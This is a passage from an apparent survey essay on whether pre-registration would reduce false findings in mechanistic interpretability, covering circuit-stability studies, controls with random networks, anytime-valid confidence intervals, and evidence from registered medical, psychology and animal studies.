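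The researcher repeats the whole method on every random copy of the network, including any search for the best layer or head, so the search has the same chance of finding something in the copies. The sufficiency test does not account for this search. But the comparison with random copies accounts only for steps that the researcher repeats. If someone spent a week adjusting the prompts until the real network gave a clear result, and then ran only the final prompts on the random copies, the comparison would favour the real network.

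Besides using a model with random weights, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomize a single block of layers, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each control rules out a different explanation, so researchers should report which they used.

The larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain head were set to zero. Write *q* for a question, *S*(*q*) for the explanation's answer and *D* for the size of the error. The quality of the explanation is its average error,

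L = average over *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, *S*(*q*)).

Researchers have to state which questions they care about, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they measure error. They should then report how much error remains and whether other explanations do equally well.

An example shows why the last requirement matters. Suppose a network has an input *X* that is either 0 or 1. Two components, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher sets *B* to 0, finds that the output still equals *X*, and concludes that *A* is the circuit. A colleague sets *A* to 0 and concludes that *B* is. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and equally small, so the researchers can't choose between them by collecting fresh data or preferring the simpler one. They have to test something new, such as what happens when they force one component to 1 while *X*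 is 0. Forcing *A* to 1 makes the output 1, which the circuit containing only *B* cannot explain. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit containing only *A* in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components.

Registration would not have helped here. The first researcher could have registered the prediction that *A* alone was enough, and it would have come true. Nanda made a similar mistake about the toy model. The evidence fitted his prediction but did not rule out another algorithm.

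*Dead Salmons* concedes that its framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing the questions or the measure that favour the explanation they like. They have to report only what they chose, so readers don't see what they tried first. The framework is not meant for exploratory work, and the paper lists pre-registration among the practices that could help the field build on its results.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for a related kind of disclosure from researchers who claim that a component causes a behaviour. These researchers would list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu audited 10 papers and then 30, and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions.

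### Looking at results as they arrive

Researchers often watch an experiment as it runs and stop when the result looks convincing. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of trials beforehand. Simmons and colleagues found that even one extra look raises the false-positive rate, and a researcher patching a network could look after every trial.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a method that allows this. The researcher chooses a score between 0 and 1, for instance the share of the normal answer that returns when a circuit's activations are patched into a run on an altered prompt. Write *θ* for the true average score, and *C*ₙ for the interval that the method gives after *n* trials. The guarantee is

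P(*θ* is in *C*ₙ for every *n* ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

With *δ* = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the researcher can check as often as they like and stop at any point.

The simpler version of the method divides the 5% error allowance, *δ*, among all possible looks. The look after trial *n* gets *δ*ₙ = 6*δ*/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to exactly *δ*. The interval extends √(ln(2/*δ*ₙ)/(2*n*)) on either side of the estimate. After 2,000 trials this distance is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 if the researcher had planned from the start to compute a single interval after 2,000 trials.

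A second version is usually much more precise. For each possible value of *θ*, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the method discards a value once the gambler betting against it reaches $20. In Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 small, this version reduced the margin after 2,000 trials to about 0.005.

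The researcher may also look for failures by trying interventions more often when they seem to break an explanation. The method then gives each of those results less weight, so the average still reflects the original mix of interventions. For example, if an intervention is tried twice as often as originally declared, each of its results counts half as much.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

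- The score has a fixed upper and lower limit.
- The prompts are independent draws from a stated distribution.
- The researcher has declared the mix of interventions, and all of them remain possible throughout.
- The researcher settles how to sample each trial before seeing its score.
- The researcher specified the quantity of interest in advance. Anyone who picks the best of *K* circuits has to correct for that, for instance by using *δ*/*K* for each.

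Asiaee applied the method to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task. Each restored about 96% or 97% of the normal answer, and 102 trials were enough to certify that the largest restored at least 90%. Shi and colleagues got a poor result for the same task, but the two findings are compatible because restoring a circuit's activations can bring back most of the answer even if the circuit does worse than the model when it runs alone.

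The choice of interventions can matter far more than the number of trials. In a test on handwritten digits, Asiaee compared a network with a compressed version while swapping some internal values for those from another image. The two agreed 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% when the chance was 50%. A researcher who tried both and published only the 98% would have a valid interval, but only for the milder test. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several settings. The method also cannot show that the researcher specified the quantity in advance, which is what a registration is for.

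### Continuous public review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking should continue after a paper is published. Its opening example is the dispute over how toy networks learn group operations, the problem Nanda's team got wrong. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations. A third found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their methods differed.

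A public platform proposed in June 2026 would let anyone post a replication, a failed experiment, a criticism or a half-finished result. Much of this material already exists in forum comments, chat servers and social media threads, but it is hard to find. For example, one forum user retested the indirect-object circuit with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The platform would give people public credit for reviews and partial contributions, to encourage more of this work.

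Users would also debate guidelines, citing experiments for and against each one, and auditors could use the guidelines that held up. Software would trace each claim to the plots and assumptions it depends on, and warn followers if any of these turned out to be false. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and say that passing a checklist should never count as proof that a study is right.

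They illustrate an audit with a hypothetical study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main patching results, then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had looked important have no effect or the opposite effect. The auditors reject the central claim and ask for a new study with better measures, registered in advance. Registering the original measure would not have revealed the mistake, but without registration the team running the new study could try several measures and keep the one that worked.

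Lan and colleagues defend drafting standards now against the objections that it is too early and that the field changes too fast. They argue that early drafts would at least show where researchers disagree, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last. They admit that the platform has no users yet, which is a serious weakness because the whole proposal depends on volunteers. Scher's worry that few people would read negative results also applies. The platform would also contain only the failures that somebody chose to post, whereas a public registry lists planned studies, so readers can at least ask what became of them.

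### How the safeguards compare with registration

The middle four columns concern choices that a researcher makes after seeing results. The last concerns failures that the researcher never publishes.

| Safeguard | Components | Prompts | Measures | Hypotheses | Unpublished failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Yes, if used once | Partly | Partly | Yes, if used once | No |
| Circuit tests (Shi and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | No | No |
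| Explicit alternatives (*Dead Salmons*) | Yes, if the whole search is repeated | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anytime-valid intervals (Asiaee) | Yes, with a correction for every candidate | Only the number of trials | No | No | No |
| Continuous review (Lan and colleagues) | If someone reruns the study | If someone reruns the study | If someone reruns the study | Partly | Only if someone posts them |
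| Registration | Yes, if the plan names them | Yes, if the plan names them | Yes, if the plan names them | Yes, if the plan names them | Partly |
| Registered Report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The entries for registration assume that the researcher did not test the plan privately before filing it. Held-out prompts partly make up for private testing, because a component chosen that way still has to work on new data. Held-out prompts score only "partly" for prompts and measures because a new sample from a badly chosen set of prompts has the same flaws, and new data does not fix a misleading measure.

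Most of the safeguards work better together. The specimen registration for GPT-2 small already included held-out sentences, a comparison with a random network and a rival hypothesis. Adding Asiaee's intervals would take a line or two and would let a researcher stop early without departing from the plan.

How much pre-registration adds to other safeguards depends partly on who can repeat the work. A sceptic can rerun a study of a small public model with different attention heads, prompts and measures. Outsiders cannot do this when a company reports on the internals of a model that only it can run, and a time-stamped plan would be one of the few things they could check.

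## Whether unplanned choices produce false findings in interpretability

Pre-registration is worth the effort only if researchers often go wrong without it. Its supporters expect unplanned choices to produce many false findings, while Olah and Jermyn think the most striking structures remain convincing however selectively researchers chose their results. The evidence from interpretability is mostly indirect, coming from studies of how much a result can change with researchers' choices and of methods that produce apparent findings when there is nothing to find. These studies do not measure how many published findings are false because of unplanned choices.

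### The choices in an ablation or probing study

A researcher who ablates or patches part of a network makes at least eight choices.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Component | Attention head, feed-forward block, single neuron, sparse autoencoder feature |
| Layer | Any of the 12 in GPT-2 small, and any word position within it |
| Prompt set | Topic, sentence template, number of prompts, which failures to drop |
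| Corruption method (how to alter the prompt for the comparison run) | Swap a name, use an unrelated sentence, add random noise |
| Type of ablation | Zeros, an average value, the value from the altered prompt |
| Measure | Accuracy, probability of the right answer, its lead over a wrong answer |
| Threshold | Size of effect that counts, number of components to keep |
| Model | Family, size, stage of training |

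Even two options for each of the eight choices would give 2⁸ = 256 versions of the study. In a probing study, the choices about corruption and ablation don't apply, but the researcher has to decide how complex a classifier to train and what accuracy it must beat.

Some of these choices look like technicalities but still change the result. Lan and colleagues point out that switching from logits (the raw scores a model gives to each word) to probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. Some corruption methods also push activations into patterns the model never normally produces, which can create effects unrelated to the behaviour under study.

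Papers do not always report the choices their authors made. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat, on open models, an earlier experiment on how a language model plans a rhyme. The earlier study had described features at the end of a line of verse that represent the planned word, and had used them to steer the model. It gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the researchers repeating it had to guess them. The method of finding features mattered even more. Scanning for features whose direction resembles the rhyme word found features near the point where the model writes the word, while tracing backwards from the output found planning features, so the same steering procedure led to two different conclusions. The replication reproduced the shape of the original curve, but no probe recovered the features that were supposed to explain it.

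### The best of 144 useless heads

Suppose that none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small has any effect on the recall of capitals. A researcher ablates each one in turn and divides the measured effect by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Each score is then a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. Write Φ(*z*) for the chance that a single score falls below *z*. If the heads are independent, the chance that all 144 do so is Φ(*z*)¹⁴⁴. This equals one half when

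Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/144) ≈ 0.995,

which gives *z* ≈ 2.6. The best head's average score is also about 2.6. Taken alone, a score of 2.6 has a p-value of about 0.009, so a researcher who reports only the best head will typically seem to have a result that is significant at the 1% level.

The same head has an expected score of zero on fresh prompts, because it scored highest on the original prompts by luck. Its chance of scoring 2.6 or more again is about one in 200.

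Fresh prompts protect much less against false findings if the researcher also chooses the measure after seeing the results. For example, the researcher might compute four measures on the fresh prompts and report the one that looks best. If there is no real effect and the measures are independent, the best of the four has an expected standardized score of about 1.0 instead of zero, and the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 19%. Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures, but the researcher is still searching the results for a favorable one.

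A false finding can survive a test on fresh prompts even if the researcher chooses the measure beforehand. The heads in this example do nothing, but real heads usually do something. Suppose that removing a certain head makes the model slightly more likely to write common words such as "the", whatever the prompt. The probability of "Paris" falls from 60% to 58%, and the probability of "Rome" falls in proportion, so the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" does not change. A researcher who tries both measures on the first prompts sees an effect only on the probability of "Paris", and keeps that measure. The probability falls to 58% again on any number of fresh prompts, because the effect is real, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the head recalls capitals.

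Pre-registration would have helped here only if the researcher had named the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" as the measure, or had promised to report both that lead and the probability of "Paris". A researcher who registered only the probability of "Paris" would have followed the plan and still reached the same false conclusion.

### How far a result can move

Vaccaro's simulation, from outside interpretability, shows how much room these choices can leave. It concerns anchoring, the tendency of people who have just seen a number to guess close to it. Vaccaro tested language models for the same bias in every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a neutral value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

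9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

For each one, Vaccaro computed an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the answer moves towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where the answer moves away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

Much of this spread may be real, since the nine models can differ in their susceptibility to anchoring and the five questions can differ in how strongly they elicit it. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether models show the bias. But the exercise does make it hard to trust a result from any single specification reported without an account of the others.

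*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in finding circuits for one task, the indirect-object sentences about Mary and John, in one model, GPT-2 small. The choices included the type of ablation, the corruption method, the measure and the threshold, and every option came from published code. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. Of 15,840 combinations of options, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these combinations drawn at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41% of them, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, produced by 28%, placed it in the late layers.

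Fixing the measure, the most influential choice, lowered the rate of disagreement only to 59%. But much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statement, the rate fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but a researcher who wanted to place the behaviour early or late could have found a respectable method for either.

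### How stable circuits are

Even when a researcher makes no choices after seeing the results, the findings depend on which prompts happen to be in the data set. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this dependence using three models and three tasks. Automatic methods usually score every connection in the network by its estimated effect on the output, average the scores over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. For GPT-2 small, the team also computed the exact effects, which is slow. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often about half their average. With the fast approximation most researchers use, it often exceeded the average.

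The team then repeated the search on altered data and compared the resulting circuits. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either one. Error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts, 100 times | 0.561 | 44% |
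| New data sets of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling destabilized the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate while the general mechanism survives a change of wording. The rows aren't strictly comparable, though, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks. Circuits that disagree with the model on 44% of prompts are also poor explanations, so their instability is not very surprising.

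The settings of the search mattered more than the data. In one test on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, the team searched for the greater-than circuit twice, changing the type of ablation and the way of averaging. The two searches returned circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Their errors were almost identical, at 19% and 20%, so a researcher could not use them to decide which circuit to publish.

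Two circuits found for the same task can differ without either being a false finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task (after A B C D A B C, the model has to continue with D), using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialized, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

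On this evidence, a search for a circuit may return any of several versions of the same mechanism. Rubin could fairly say that choosing one of them does no harm. But a researcher would do harm by comparing the versions and reporting that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

Mahale checked whether this could explain the disagreement in GPT-2 small and concluded that it could not. Two circuits for the same task tended to get different prompts right, agreeing hardly more often than expected by chance given their accuracy. This evidence is weaker for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Makou and colleagues used one search method and varied the words, whereas Mahale varied the method and included many tiny circuits that performed little better than guessing. It seems likely that careful searches find interchangeable circuits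 when they use the same method, but often do not when they use different methods.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method explains it as convincingly as it explains a trained network, the method has a problem that careful planning will not solve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that Adebayo and colleagues found this problem in saliency maps in 2018 by randomizing networks' weights.

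In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote an explanation of each feature based on text that activated it, and the team scored the explanation by how well it helped a language model pick out the words that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the team fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the method does not give high scores to everything.

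Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. The random networks may have preserved structure already in the text, in which case the explanations were accurate but described the language rather than anything the network had learned. The gap in scores was wider in small models, which agrees with earlier work on single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score is useful but insufficient evidence.

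Causal methods can fail in the same way. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for a map from its variables to the network's activations. The map is good if swapping the activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The paper also found near-perfect maps in practice, even for randomly initialized Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which avoids this result but assumes that networks represent information linearly.

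A result on a random network can come from running many tests rather than from an invalid method. *Dead Salmons* describes a demonstration using a version of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Across many layers and directions, a number of correlations between the network's activations and whether a review was positive had p-values below 0.05. As with the 144 heads, correcting for the number of tests would remove the problem, and so would a registration that named one layer and one direction.

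### Circuits that belong to no particular task

Researchers who find a circuit for a task usually check that removing it hurts performance more than removing random components does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether such a circuit is specific to that task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to extract circuits and 200 others to measure the effects of removing them.

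At the level of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the circuits looked good by the usual standards. With one of the two search methods, a task's circuit typically covered 89% of the components that mattered for an individual example, and for most tasks removing it did more damage than removing random components. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. In one of the Llama models, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 were feed-forward blocks, which probably do work that every task needs.

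Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but the circuit typically covered only 4% of the neurons that mattered for an individual example. The second search method led to the same broad conclusions but found very different circuits. For a given task, the component circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

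A registered study could easily have missed this. The prediction that removing the circuit would do more damage than removing random components would have come true for most tasks, on prompts the researcher had never seen. The researcher would have been wrong to call it the circuit for that task, but only a comparison with other tasks could have shown this. Lin and Liu list similar unstated assumptions. Researchers who use activation patching assume, for instance, that the patch does not switch on a normally dormant parallel pathway, and those who use sparse autoencoders often assume that the features are the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up the activations.

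### Two accounts of one small network

The dispute over how toy networks compose group elements is the clearest case of reviewed interpretability papers contradicting each other. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and must output the single rearrangement *z* that has the same effect as performing both.

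Nanda's team gave the first account in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). The network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, written *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*), and multiplies the two. It then scores each possible answer *z* by

trace of *ρ*(*x*)*ρ*(*y*)*ρ*(*z*⁻¹),

where *z*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *z*, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer.

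Stander and colleagues used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They did not find the matrices in the weights. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into blocks called cosets, for example by where they send a particular object, and the network favours the answer that shares the most blocks with the true one. Their account also explains why the first team saw signs of matrices, because counting shared blocks gives scores that correlate with the trace.

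*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both sides had correctly described the individual neurons in all the networks examined. Neither paper had explained how the neurons work together. The first did not explain how the network multiplies the matrices, and the second constrained the weights so little that a network could fit its description and still give wrong answers. In the new account, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only reorder, and it uses one neuron for each pair of vectors.

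This explained why networks in the first paper learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs only 5 vectors, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could be used to prove that a network is accurate without trying every input, which they argued should be possible for anyone who understands the network. They trained 100 networks and wrote programs that used each explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy. The programs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. They gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks, and in many of these the team could see where the network departed from the explanation. The programs based on the coset explanation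 gave no guarantee for any network. A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it, because the program may guarantee less than the explanation supports.

Registration probably would not have prevented the dispute. Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account with results from a series of interventions on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where that account could not be true, the results still agreed with it. The predictions would therefore have succeeded even if they had been registered in advance.

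### Which of these errors registration would have prevented

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, and pre-registration could have done more to prevent some of them than others.

| Problem | Example | Would registration have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The result depends on accidents of the data or on the researcher's settings | The best of 144 heads, the correlations in a random BERT | Yes, where the researcher chose among results. It does not make an unstable method stable. |
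| Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | The account of group composition that fails for half the networks | No, though a registered standard of fit would make the failure plain |
| Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The greater-than circuits with three connections in common | Only if the plan names the rivals and a test that separates them |
| The measure does not match the claim | Scores for autoencoder features, circuits that serve every task | Only if the plan includes the right control |

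The evidence for the last two problems is stronger than the evidence that interpretability researchers often pick the best of many results. That may be partly because anyone can check a method for flaws, but readers can't see the analyses that researchers dropped. The problems also make each other worse. When several circuits fit equally well, a researcher can choose the one that suits their story without lowering any score.

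Many errors are more mundane. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads an interpretability project and runs its code. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, mostly because the code did not run properly, with missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. Registration would not have prevented these failures. However, a missing package does not make a finding false, and the standard was strict, since a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs.

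Pre-registration might have caught other errors. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model, but the evaluator got 0.72. The results differed because the agent had used only some of the examples. The agents had left written plans, so the evaluator could compare these with what they ran and look for places where they had replaced one method with another without saying so. The human projects often had no such plan, so Bai and colleagues had to reconstruct their goals and methods from the finished paper, which would not show any change of plan.

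## What pre-registration achieved in psychology, medicine and machine learning

Medical researchers and psychologists have registered enough studies for others to compare them with unregistered ones. Most comparisons count positive results, meaning those that support the hypothesis or show that a treatment works. If unplanned choices produce many false findings, registered studies should have fewer positive results. They have far fewer in some comparisons, but just as many in one that paired similar psychology studies.

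### Large heart trials

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funds many large trials of treatments for heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 of its trials of drugs and dietary supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

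A heart trial measures many things, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries. Without registration, a team could wait for the results and then present whichever measure had improved as the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the team reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those teams had been free to switch outcomes, nearly half of the later trials could have claimed success, not far below the 57% for earlier trials. Some of these benefits may well have been real, since a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks. But readers would have thought that the treatment had done what the trial set out to test.

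Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in positive results. About 60% of the trials in both periods used placebos, so a shift towards comparing treatments with effective drugs is unlikely to explain it. Drug companies were involved in almost all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Journals' tendency to reject negative results is also an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in running most of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

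In about 16 of the 30 earlier trials on their list, the main outcome was an intermediate sign such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which is usually easier to change than the number of deaths. Only about 4 of the 25 later trials had a main outcome of this kind. This difference does not explain the drop, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, roughly 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

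Many registrations were also late. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so most teams registered a trial that was already under way. A late registration still commits a team to a main outcome before publication, but readers cannot tell from it whether the team chose that outcome before any data came in.

### Registered Reports in psychology

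The largest contrast in psychology is between ordinary papers and Registered Reports, which journals accept before any results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports they could find by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

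The figure of 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Write *π* for the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and call the chance that a study detects a true effect its power. If researchers test each hypothesis once at the 5% level and publish everything, the expected share of positive results is

*π* × power + (1 − *π*) × 0.05.

If every hypothesis were true and every study had 90% power, the rate of positive results would be 90%. But psychologists usually test some false hypotheses too, and Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier presentation of the project, noted that their studies are notorious for low power. The 96% figure is somewhat inflated because it counts hypotheses that the results supported only in part, but a rate that high is still very hard to reach without selective reporting. A rate of 44% is much easier to explain, since it would be expected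 if about 46% of the hypotheses were true and the studies had 90% power.

Part of the gap may come from the kinds of studies researchers submit as Registered Reports. Someone who doubts a published finding has a good reason to repeat the study in this format, because the journal will publish the result even if the finding does not replicate. If many Registered Reports are replications of doubtful findings, fewer of their hypotheses will be true.

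*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) made a more careful comparison, matching each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers. The Registered Reports again found support for fewer of their hypotheses. O'Mahony also checked 12 papers of each kind for HARKing and found some in the ordinary papers and none in the Registered Reports, but this sample is too small to settle much.

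None of this shows that writing down a plan reduces false findings, because a Registered Report also comes with a promise of publication. Suppose that psychologists working in the ordinary way get positive results 44% of the time, exactly as in the Registered Reports, and that nobody tries more than one analysis. If every positive result reaches a journal but only one negative result in 30 does, the published share of positive results is

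0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56 × 1/30) ≈ 0.96.

The whole gap could therefore come from unpublished negative results. Flexible analysis probably contributes too, and Scheel and colleagues suggest that either or both could be responsible. But an ordinary registration directly addresses only flexible analysis.

Supporters of registration sometimes overlook this difference. In an editorial introducing templates for toxicologists, Mellor and colleagues write that preregistration "seems to work", and cite Scheel and colleagues for the increase in negative results. But Scheel and colleagues studied only Registered Reports. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) make the narrower claim that early evidence shows Registered Reports working as intended, and add that they are not a universal solution.

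### Pairs of registered and unregistered studies

The most relevant comparison for anyone considering an ordinary registration excluded Registered Reports. It matched each of 193 registered psychology studies with an unregistered paper from the same year that cited many of the same works. All the registered studies had earned either a journal's badge for pre-registration or a $1,000 prize that the Center for Open Science offered to researchers who registered and published a study.

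| Comparison of 193 pairs | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies that calculated the sample size they needed | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |
| Average number of citations | 18.3 | 15.1 |

The researchers had registered their own predictions. They expected the registered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found no significant difference in either. They also expected fewer serious errors in the reported statistics, but did not find fewer. Their predictions about sample sizes were correct, and the registered studies took no longer to get through peer review.

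In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, the psychologist Conway (2026) treats this as a serious failure. Conway compares registration to an experimental treatment that has not passed its manipulation check, the test of whether the treatment changed what it was supposed to change. Conway argues that if registration stops researchers from searching for positive results, registered studies should contain fewer of them. Conway accepts that registration can play a small role in quality control, and objects mainly to people who would let one failed registered replication outweigh hundreds of unregistered studies.

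The objection to giving one study so much weight is reasonable, but the similar shares of positive results are weaker evidence against registration than Conway suggests, because the researchers counted results differently in the two groups. For registered studies, they took the first result that matched each registered hypothesis. Unregistered studies have no such list, so the researchers took every result in the results section except technical checks and results labelled exploratory. Many of these were probably minor results that the authors had little reason to want to be positive. That may be why the unregistered share was only 68%, when Scheel and colleagues found 96% for the first hypothesis in ordinary papers.

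The estimate is also imprecise. Positive results made up 68% of the unregistered studies, and given that figure, the researchers' 99% confidence interval allows a share of about 55% to 79% in the registered ones. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but registration could still have lowered the share by ten points.

Registered and unregistered studies can also report the same share of positive results while differing in how many of those results are true. Suppose that half of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose also that unregistered studies have small samples, which give them 50% power, and that flexible analysis raises their false-positive rate to 20%. Registered studies have larger samples, which raise their power to 70%, and their false-positive rate is the intended 5%.

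| Invented example, per 1,000 hypotheses | True positives | False positives | Share positive | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | 250 | 100 | 35% | 29% |
| Registered | 350 | 25 | 37.5% | 7% |

Comparing only the shares of positive results would suggest that registration had done nothing. The researchers considered this possibility and found that adjusting for sample size made no difference, but they describe the check as crude. A better test would be to replicate studies of both kinds and compare the results.

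Conway also doubts that psychology had a replication crisis for registration to solve. That is hard to reconcile with the Open Science Collaboration's project, in which only 36% of the significant findings were significant again when the studies were repeated. But registration may still have done little to solve the problem. The 193 pairs give no good evidence that ordinary registration has reduced false findings in psychology. They do suggest that people who register use larger samples, which is valuable whatever the reason.

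The comparison itself shows how a registration can work well. When the researchers analysed the data, they realized that some registered hypotheses predicted no effect, so counting a significant result as a success made no sense in those cases. They departed from their plan by leaving these hypotheses out, disclosed the change, and also reported the planned analysis. The two results were almost identical, so readers could see for themselves that the change made little difference.

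### Animal experiments

Registration is newer in animal research. *Preregistration Works*, a preprint that reviewers discussed in 2026, compares 22 registered papers on animal experiments with two sets of unregistered ones, 13 by the same authors and 20 from the same journals. The main measure, scored from 0 to 1, was how fully each paper followed the ten essential items of ARRIVE, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting animal experiments.

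The registered papers scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.64 for unregistered papers by the same authors and 0.59 for papers from the same journals. The registered papers also had a lower risk of bias, for instance in how the researchers allocated animals to groups. Careful people choosing to register cannot alone explain the higher scores, because their unregistered papers should then have scored about as well.

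In *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026) thought that the preprint's title claimed too much. The samples are small, and a team may register only its more rigorous experiments. Teams also improve their reporting over time, and some journals enforce the ARRIVE guidelines more strictly than others. The reviewers also question whether following ARRIVE is a good guide to whether an experiment is sound, since a paper can describe a poor experiment thoroughly.

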